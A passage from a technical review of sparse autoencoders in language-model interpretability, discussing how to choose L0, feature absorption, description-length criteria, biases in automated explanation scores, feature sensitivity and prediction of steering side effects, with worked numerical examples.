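The tilt removes an amount of error roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ and adds an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of perpendicular concepts, as long as some tokens contain more concepts than the number of features the autoencoder can fire on a token. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum of the error, which explains why training moved away from it.

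The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments, though. It predicts a positive tilt between any two concepts that compete for a firing, but uncorrelated concepts did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The missing piece is probably the decoder's constant vector, which the proof leaves out. As an extreme case, suppose the feature for concept 0 never gets to fire. The constant vector and feature 1 must then make up for it as well as they can. With the frequencies of the five-concept model and all strengths equal to 1, the best values are:

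| Correlation | Concept 0 present when feature 1 is silent | Concept 0 present when feature 1 fires | Best amount in the constant vector | Best amount in feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 64% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 56% | 16% | 0.56 | −0.40 |

The constant vector adds the same amount of concept 0 on every token, so feature 1 only has to correct that amount on the tokens where it fires. The correction has the same sign as the correlation, as in the experiments.

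Reconstruction error can also be misleading when L0 is correct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that an accurate reconstruction of one dominant direction can hide a large error in everything else. If that direction accounts for 93% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 97.7% of the total.

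### When L0 is too high

When an autoencoder can fire more features than there are concepts in the input, the correct dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, but so do many others. Suppose one feature has the direction $c_1 - 0.3\,c_2$ and another has the direction $c_2$. If only concept 1 is present, the autoencoder can reproduce it exactly by firing the first feature at 1 and the second at 0.3. This wrong dictionary needs two firings where the correct one needs one, but when L0 is high enough, the extra firing carries no penalty.

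In the 50-concept model, an L0 of 18 produced some features that mixed concepts, although many others were correct. Errors from too high an L0 were also easier to undo than errors from too low an L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a training run at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder ended with the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised L0 to 11, many features stayed wrong. It therefore seems safer to approach the target L0 from above, as Anthropic's 2025 recipe does.

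### Decoder similarity as a test of L0

To estimate the true L0 of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

If two features for perpendicular concepts both include part of a third concept, their decoder vectors are no longer perpendicular. If each vector has length 1 and the shared component has size $\gamma$ in both, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to $\gamma^2$. In the 50-concept model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum was in roughly the same place when the 50 concepts had only 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap.

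JumpReLU autoencoders also had their lowest similarity near an L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them with Anthropic's 2025 recipe and found that a wide range of penalty coefficients gave an L0 close to the true one. On this synthetic data at least, the penalty partly compensated for a badly chosen coefficient.

The measure needs no text or labels, and decoder norms don't affect it because it compares only directions. It detects strong mixing better than mild mixing. Two random vectors with 2,000 entries have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.018. If all features shared a component of 0.3, the average would rise to about 0.09, but with a component of 0.1 it would rise only to about 0.020. Concepts whose true directions are similar also raise the average, so a single value of $c_{\text{dec}}$ is hard to interpret on its own. Interpreting it requires training a series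 of autoencoders with different L0 values and comparing their $c_{\text{dec}}$ values.

### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each. As a separate check, they ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, training a simple classifier in each to detect a labelled property of a text from only a few features.

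In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. This agreement is the main evidence that the synthetic results carry over to language models, but it depends on how one reads the similarity curves. Llama's curve has a clear minimum, while Gemma's is nearly flat over a wide range above 200 that includes its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the elbow, the point just before the sharp rise, although they used the minimum in the synthetic model.

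In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on the probing tasks at high L0, perhaps because each of its features has its own threshold.

Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, according to a survey by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso of those listed by both Neuronpedia and SAELens. If the right value is nearer 200, their features also fire too rarely on average. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, raising L0 from 50 to 200 raises the average firing frequency from 0.15% to 0.61%.

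Mixing could also make steering less predictable. If the feature for "dog" also contains parts of "cat", "bird" and "fish", adding its decoder vector pushes the model towards a combination that would never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains the disappointing results of steering with sparse autoencoders, but they did not test it.

They acknowledge that the minimum of their measure can be too broad to identify one best value, and that the measure agrees imperfectly with probing, especially at high L0. They recommend using it mainly to rule out clearly wrong values, and alongside other tests where labelled data exist. They examined only a few layers and assumed that every concept corresponds to a single direction.

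### Is there a single correct L0?

The same L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this at an L0 of 750 in layer 12 by measuring how far the activation vectors extend along each decoder vector. Most of these projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of large projections also appeared. They interpret this as some features becoming cleaner while others became more mixed. BatchTopK has a single threshold, so it can't correct both groups at once.

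The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 features for the 50 synthetic concepts, features were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts present in a sample. Those features still contained parts of the concepts that had no feature of their own. The estimate of 200 for Gemma and Llama therefore applies to dictionaries of 32,768 features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect a lower value for smaller ones.

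An earlier study of Gemma 2 2B points to lower values of L0. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well single features from Gemma Scope recognise the first letter of a word. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a feature fires on most of the right words and few of the wrong ones. The average score was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter. A rare letter such as Z scored best at the lowest L0, while others did best at around 30 to 50, so they warn against concluding that there is one optimal L0. The higher estimate of 200 relies partly on probes that combine several features, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

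A more basic objection is that there may be no unique correct dictionary. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, describe this as an open question because separately trained autoencoders decompose the same activations inconsistently. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that correlated inputs and alternative dictionaries can leave the answer ambiguous even without shrinkage.

Training may also fail to find a correct dictionary even when the data has one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data, with settings fully matched to the data. Three of them explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts. Good reconstruction with wrong features evidently has causes other than a wrong L0.

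### Description length as an alternative

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of accuracy. A description has to state which features fire and how strongly. If each activation takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $m$ features, the length per token is at most about

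$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m).$$

Lowering L0 reduces the number of terms, but keeping the same accuracy usually requires a larger dictionary, which adds bits to each term. For an autoencoder from the early GPT-2 release, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 features and 7 bits per activation, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the original vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

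At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than 1,405, which supports their point that the sparsest dictionary doesn't have the shortest description. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary autoencoder, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the two extremes explain all of it.

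They also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with a very low L0 learned whole digits that resembled training images, and those with a high L0 learned small fragments. An autoencoder with an intermediate L0 gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

The approach gives a definite answer to whether a combination of concepts deserves its own feature. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder could learn a feature for each, or learn three features: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because it needs only one firing when both are present. A feature that is either on or off and fires with frequency $p$ takes an average of

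$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. The result then depends on how often A and B occur together:

| Tokens with both concepts | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The shorter description has the higher L0 when concepts are independent, but includes the combined feature when they are strongly correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would call that feature a mixture, because they define correctness by the directions that generated the data. Judged by description length, a combined feature is better whenever the combination is common enough.

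They also object that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a given dictionary size, because it is comparable only between autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, and that error changes with L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge the practical problem of having to train many autoencoders to find the best one.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also produce wrong features when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder can use one fewer active feature on this word by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of its "short" feature and leaving its "starts with S" feature inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption.

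Suppose a general concept occurs on 5% of tokens, and a specific one occurs on 1%, only ever alongside the general one. Their directions are perpendicular, and both have strength 1.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency, general feature | 5% | 4% |
| Firing frequency, specific feature | 1% | 1% |
| Sum of the two frequencies | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Contribution size, general feature | 1 | 1 |
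| Contribution size, specific feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens with the general concept on which its feature fires | 100% | 80% |

Absorption lowers L0 by 0.01 without changing the reconstruction, so a plot of error against L0 shows an improvement. The general feature now misses a fifth of the tokens it should fire on, but we can't tell this from its frequency of 4%. Its mean activation when active is unchanged, and its strongest examples are still all correct.

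Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers an L1 penalty. In their proof, the specific feature's decoder vector grows longer, which can lower an L1 penalty by itself, as the third section explained. The result survives if the penalty applies to contribution sizes instead. If $\delta$ is the share of the general direction that moves into the specific feature, the sum of the contributions on a token with both concepts is

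$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption.

Minimizing description length doesn't remove the incentive for absorption unless the code accounts for the hierarchy. Sending the two features independently takes 0.367 bits per token without absorption and 0.323 with it. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending the specific feature only when the general one is active. In this example, that reduces the description length without absorption to 0.3225 bits, just below the 0.3231 bits with absorption.

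*Sparse but Wrong* uses a numerical example to show how closely absorption is related to an L0 that is too low. Concept 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with concept 2 on another 40%, but concept 2 never occurs alone. Only one feature may fire at a time. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4, and a moderately mixed one has an error of 0.154. A dictionary with complete absorption, where one feature represents concept 1 and another represents both concepts together, would have no error.

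### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a synthetic model with four concepts. When the concepts were independent, an L1 autoencoder learned them perfectly. When concept 1 occurred only with concept 0, the feature for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present.

When the strength of the general concept varied, absorption was only partial. On one sample with both concepts at strength 1, the general feature fired at 0.22, and it turned off when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption can therefore lower a feature's mean activation while the feature still fires in many of the same cases.

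They also found absorption with BatchTopK, in a model with 12 concepts and L0 set to 2. But the stated frequencies imply a true L0 of about 2.14. Absorption reduces the average number of firings needed from 2.14 to 1.90, which is within the limit of 2. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BatchTopK would absorb concepts if L0 were high enough to represent them all. By contrast, under an L1 penalty or a penalty on firings, absorption lowers the loss whatever the coefficient.

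In real language models, they studied the first letters of words, for which the right answer is known. One Gemma Scope autoencoder, for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a feature for that word did. The "short" feature's decoder vector was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main feature's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they took the S direction out of its decoder vector, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

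To measure how often this happens, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to recognise a letter from the model's activation vectors.
2. Find the feature, or small group of features, that best detects the letter.
3. Collect the words that the classifier gets right but on which none of these features fire.
4. Find the feature whose removal most harms the model's answer on each of these words.
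5. Count a case of absorption if that feature has some of the letter's direction and a clearly larger effect than any other.
6. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the classifier got right.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. Most came from Gemma Scope, but the researchers also trained L1 autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders and varied considerably between letters. A wider dictionary has more specific features that can each absorb part of a general one, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of avoiding each firing.

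The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. All this evidence comes from first letters, so the rates may not apply to subjects such as medicine or deception.

SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version of the absorption measure that works in every layer. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version measures how much each feature contributes to the letter's direction instead of removing the feature. Absorption rates from the two measures aren't interchangeable. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers from SAEBench results that absorption is high at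 low L0.

### What newer designs change

Matryoshka training works against absorption because the first features in the dictionary have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. If "starts with S" is among the first features and a feature for "short" is not, then when "starts with S" fails to fire on the word "short", no other feature can correct the error in that reconstruction. According to Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, SAEBench found Matryoshka autoencoders the strongest at moderate L0 across its tests, which include absorption. However, the first part of the dictionary is itself a narrow dictionary, so it may mix correlated concepts, as the 25-feature autoencoder did even at its best L0.

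Zhang and colleagues analyse a different error, in which a general feature replaces the specific ones. They also call this absorption. For example, if a token contains $k$ kinds of fruit, an autoencoder could fire $k$ specific features and reconstruct it perfectly, or fire one "fruit" feature and lose the differences. If each kind differs from the general direction by a vector of length $\alpha$, the single feature is cheaper under a firing penalty when

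$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two kinds of fruit and $1.5\alpha^2$ with three. Zhang and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training lowers it to $\alpha^2$, because the general feature fires anyway and each specific feature must then reduce reconstruction error by more than the sparsity penalty it adds. So a design that protects general features from gaps could lose specific ones at a lower penalty.

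In synthetic data, the threshold matched the exact costs within 15% in all 30 settings. TopK autoencoders switched within one firing of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept both the general feature and features for the differences.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose another solution, which is to arrange the autoencoder's features in trees so that a specific feature can fire only if its general one does. "Short" could then no longer keep "starts with S" from firing. L0 would be higher, since the two features in the example above would again account for 0.06 firings per token instead of 0.05. On a plot of error against L0, this autoencoder would look worse than one with absorption, even though its general feature fires on every token where it should.

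## Do these numbers predict whether a feature is interpretable or useful?

The answer depends on what one wants from a feature. Researchers test at least four kinds of quality, and a feature can do well on one and badly on another:

| Kind of quality | Usual test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | Predict from a written description where the feature fires | Whether the feature misses some occurrences of the concept |
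| Sensitivity | Check whether the feature fires on new texts that contain the concept | Whether the language model uses the feature |
| Clean steering | Add the decoder vector and measure intended and unintended effects | Whether the model relies on this direction when nobody intervenes |
| Use by the model | Change the feature and trace the effect on the model's output | Whether anyone can describe the feature |

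For instance, the "starts with S" feature in the previous section fires mostly on the right words but misses "short", so its explanation is correct but its sensitivity is imperfect. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a sentiment feature, which may predict whether a text is positive, or help make the model write positively, without being part of how the model itself judges sentiment.

### How firing frequency distorts explanation scores

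*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure behind most explanation scores. A language model reads texts on which a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict whether the feature fires on other texts. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the explanation score in SAEBench is the share of test sequences for which this prediction is correct.

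The difficulty of this test depends on which sequences it includes. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires in only about 0.13% of 128-token sequences, so on random text the prediction "never fires" would be right about 99.87% of the time, whatever the feature represents. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens and its firings are independent, only about one sequence in 700,000 has no firing, so the prediction "always fires" would almost always be right. Plain accuracy on random text would therefore make very rare and very frequent features look easy to explain.

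Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the test sequences. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 sequences on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't, so a constant answer scores 50%. But a description that is too broad can still score well on a balanced test. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" got a high score.

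Suppose this feature fires in one sequence in 10,000, while "stop" occurs in one in 1,000. The broad description gets all 50 active sequences right. Only 0.09% of the other sequences contain "stop", so its expected accuracy is above 99.9%. On ordinary text, however, nine out of ten of its predicted firings don't happen. Gao and colleagues say this kind of failure gets worse as features become rarer and more specific.

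Changing the scoring formula helps only partly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which studies features for rare concepts, uses the F1 score, which gives "never fires" a zero. The "stop" description has an F1 score of 0.18 on ordinary text but close to 1 on the balanced test. A score for a rare feature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the feature fires in the test set.

The bias can also work against sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that its features fire less often on a given piece of text than the units it compares them with, which probably lowers the features' scores.

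Very rare features may get no score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* ran 10 million tokens through an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features. With passages of 256 tokens, 30% of the features in an average layer fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired. An average score therefore describes only the features that fire often enough on the chosen text to be scored.

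### Do frequent or rare features have better explanations?

Few studies compare explanation quality across the whole range of feature frequencies. At the upper end, the studies discussed in earlier sections found many dense features that nobody can yet explain, and a small, inconsistent disadvantage for dominant features.

Matching features on firing frequency is normally a sensible control, but it can mislead when almost none of the matched features are interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, first compared the most and least stable features after matching them on firing frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature had a clear meaning. The study then moved to features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing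 frequency.

In language models, a feature's rarity is also related to its reproducibility across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) scored every feature in two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each. The average score was 0.72, and half of the features scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Features that appeared in only one training run mostly had low or average scores, though some scored high. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such unstable features fire less often than stable ones. A lower average score for rare features could therefore reflect their rarity, their instability or the scoring method.

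*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, offers more direct evidence that frequency matters, though from synthetic data. They generated 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6%. All four types of autoencoder recovered almost only the most frequent concepts. TopK recovered the most, 43%, compared with 7% to 9% for the other three.

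Recovery depended on the type of autoencoder as well as on frequency. When every concept occurred on 0.625% of samples, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 concepts, but BatchTopK recovered only 3. These frequencies are also for concepts, not features, and a feature that fires often may still mix several concepts.

### High scores from models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model:

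- In one version, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the weights.
- Another did the same but kept the trained vectors that stand for individual tokens at the input and output.
- The last used the model's own weights from before training.

As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for every input token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens the features fire on.

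With the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The high scores may be correct. A model with random weights still turns each word into a recognisable vector, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that fires only on the word "bank". The description "fires on 'bank'" is then accurate, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned.

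To check how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a feature's total activation is spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it stayed lower. Explanation scores don't capture this difference, and firing frequency doesn't either, because a feature for one common word can fire as often as a feature for an abstract idea.

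A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The commenter was also not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data. The main point still holds, because the scores people cite for trained models come from the same kind of procedure.

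### High scores from random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They mainly used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and decoder vectors.
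- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

At an L0 of 160, BatchTopK features had an average explanation score of 0.90 after full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. About 30% of features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. At an L0 of 225, a probe that used only the single best feature to recognise a labelled property was right about 70% of the time with a trained or frozen decoder, and 65% with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a given property by chance.

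They also tested whether features allow precise edits. For example, transferring activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher L0 values, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen decoder up to 0.78.

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, but training can still change its directions substantially. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept direction that was initially perpendicular to it. That is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The encoder is also free to learn. The fully frozen versions are a better test of randomness, and they were clearly worse at editing and reconstruction. With JumpReLU,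 they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training.

The single-feature probe gave the same result with random decoder vectors as with learned ones. L0 and decoder norm couldn't have distinguished the two, because the comparison held L0 equal and the random vectors had length 1. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They suggest that a new design should at least beat these baselines by a wide margin.

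### Sensitivity

The examples on which a feature fires can't show where it fails to fire. In 2024, Conerly and colleagues gave the example of a "flower" feature that might fire on a description of one flower but not another.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the problem without using written descriptions, so that a bad description couldn't be mistaken for a bad feature:

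1. Collect 15 passages on which the feature fires.
2. Have a language model write 10 new passages that resemble them.
3. Count the share of new passages on which the feature fires.

The study sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features and an L0 of 107. Removing features that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened left 2,061. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06) or with the similarity of a feature's decoder vector to its nearest neighbour (0.06), and it correlated weakly with the explanation score (0.24).

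Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The passages seem to have been fair tests. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

The low correlation with frequency doesn't cover very rare features, because each feature needed 15 passages from a sample of 2 million tokens. Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, with 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. This is consistent with feature absorption, which increases with width.

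Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied how $k$ affects sensitivity in TopK autoencoders. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature that fires on the original also fires on the paraphrase. On layer 8 of GPT-2, they trained autoencoders with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the average sensitivity of features that fire in 0.5% to 5% of cases, which they call rare:

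| $k$ | Sensitivity, averaged over widths | Width | Sensitivity, averaged over $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points, while width made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so the drop in sensitivity would not show up in the usual plot of error against L0.

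Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to competition at the cutoff between the $k$-th and the next-largest reading. With a larger $k$, the cutoff falls among many closely spaced readings, so a small change in wording can reorder them. At a width of 12,288 and $k = 128$, the readings on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of examples. One feature ranked 128th on the original text fell to 155th on the paraphrase and stopped firing, although the meaning hadn't changed.

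A feature's margin, its activation minus the cutoff, predicted which firings would disappear. Firings closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6%. Strongly firing features tend to be further above the cutoff, so mean activation when active should help predict sensitivity in a TopK autoencoder. But cutoffs differ between tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested the margin of individual firings instead of a feature's average.

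The "rare" band, from 0.5% to 5%, also makes the effect of $k$ harder to interpret. At a width of 12,288, the average firing frequency is at most 0.26% with $k = 32$ and 1.04% with $k = 128$. The band is therefore entirely above the average in the first autoencoder but includes it in the second, so part of the drop could come from comparing different kinds of features. Features that fire less than 0.5% of the time are missing from the results, even though they make up most of many dictionaries.

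Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend: for a given width, average sensitivity was slightly higher at higher L0. Their largest test used JumpReLU, which doesn't fix how many features can be active, but they saw the same general trend in a noisier comparison of seven designs. The tests also differ in their inputs, since Tian and colleagues ran the autoencoder on new passages, while Huang and colleagues applied it to the average of all the vectors in a text. It isn't clear which difference matters most.

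Huang and colleagues then added a training term. When a feature is active on a text, the term keeps it ranked above its closest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On texts not used to develop the method, sensitivity in the same band rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error and the share of live features hardly changed. Two GPT-2 autoencoders can therefore have nearly the same L0, error and number of dead features but differ by 9 points in sensitivity. The method raised sensitivity by only 1.7 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

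### Can feature statistics predict clean steering?

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether summary numbers are useful. Duan studied 300 features from each of four public autoencoders. For each feature, Duan added the decoder vector once, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of texts on which the feature fired strongly, weakly or not at all, and measured two outcomes.

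Stability is how consistently steering pushes the model's output scores in the same direction. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in all output scores on text $t$, and $\bar\Delta$ is its average over $N$ texts, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \cos(\Delta_t, \bar\Delta).$$

A value of 1 means that the direction is the same on every text. A second version ignores the sign of each cosine. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05. The main version divides this number by the size of the effect on the output. Without this division, a feature could appear clean only because steering with it does very little.

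Duan then predicted these outcomes from statistics that require no steering. They describe the geometry of the decoder vectors, how features fire and fire together, and how strongly a decoder vector acts directly on the output scores. The main set of predictors left out activation strength. Duan fitted a linear model on four fifths of the features and tested it on the rest, then repeated this for each fifth. The gains below are differences in rank correlation, averaged over eight outcomes:

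| Model and autoencoder | Gain over firing frequency alone | Gain over activation strength alone | Rank correlation with stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.249 | 0.554 |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.421 | 0.299 | 0.590 |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 0.451 | 0.386 | 0.447 |

The larger set of statistics was better than frequency or activation strength in every model. The comparison may make frequency look somewhat weaker than it is, because Duan measured it only at the last token of 2,048 texts. A feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens would fire about 10 times in that sample, so its measured frequency would have a relative error of about 31%.

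The best predictor varied by model. In GPT-2, the best predictor of how many later features a feature affects was the similarity of its decoder vector to its nearest neighbours (correlation 0.466). In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of that number was the decoder vector's direct effect on the output scores. In Gemma, the length of the encoder row was the best predictor of stability.

Decoder norm stood out in Llama, where its correlation was 0.727 with the size of the intervention and 0.366 with stability. The first correlation follows largely from the design, because with a fixed coefficient, a longer decoder vector produces a larger intervention. The second is more informative, but it is half as large and may partly reflect the same difference in intervention size. He and colleagues describe converting decoder norms to 1 for *Llama Scope*, but the norms must have varied in the files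 Duan used, because a constant norm could not have correlated with either measure.

Duan also checked whether the predictions help in choosing features. For each model, a formula fitted to some of the features ranked the others from clean to messy, and Duan steered with both ends of the ranking on new texts:

| Model | Stability (ignoring sign), clean and messy | Collateral spread per unit of effect, clean and messy |
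|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its improvement in collateral spread was no longer significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. With a Llama dictionary four times as wide, prediction still worked, but the benefit for choosing features was less consistent and appeared in stability instead of collateral spread.

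This is better evidence for fitting a new formula to each dictionary than for any general rule about which features steer well. The main experiments used the same steering coefficient in every model, although activation vectors differ greatly in length between models. The steering was therefore stronger relative to the activations in some models than in others, which may explain some of the differences in their results.

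### Does the language model use the feature?

Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others. To illustrate it, suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers use only the second, which is normally 0.

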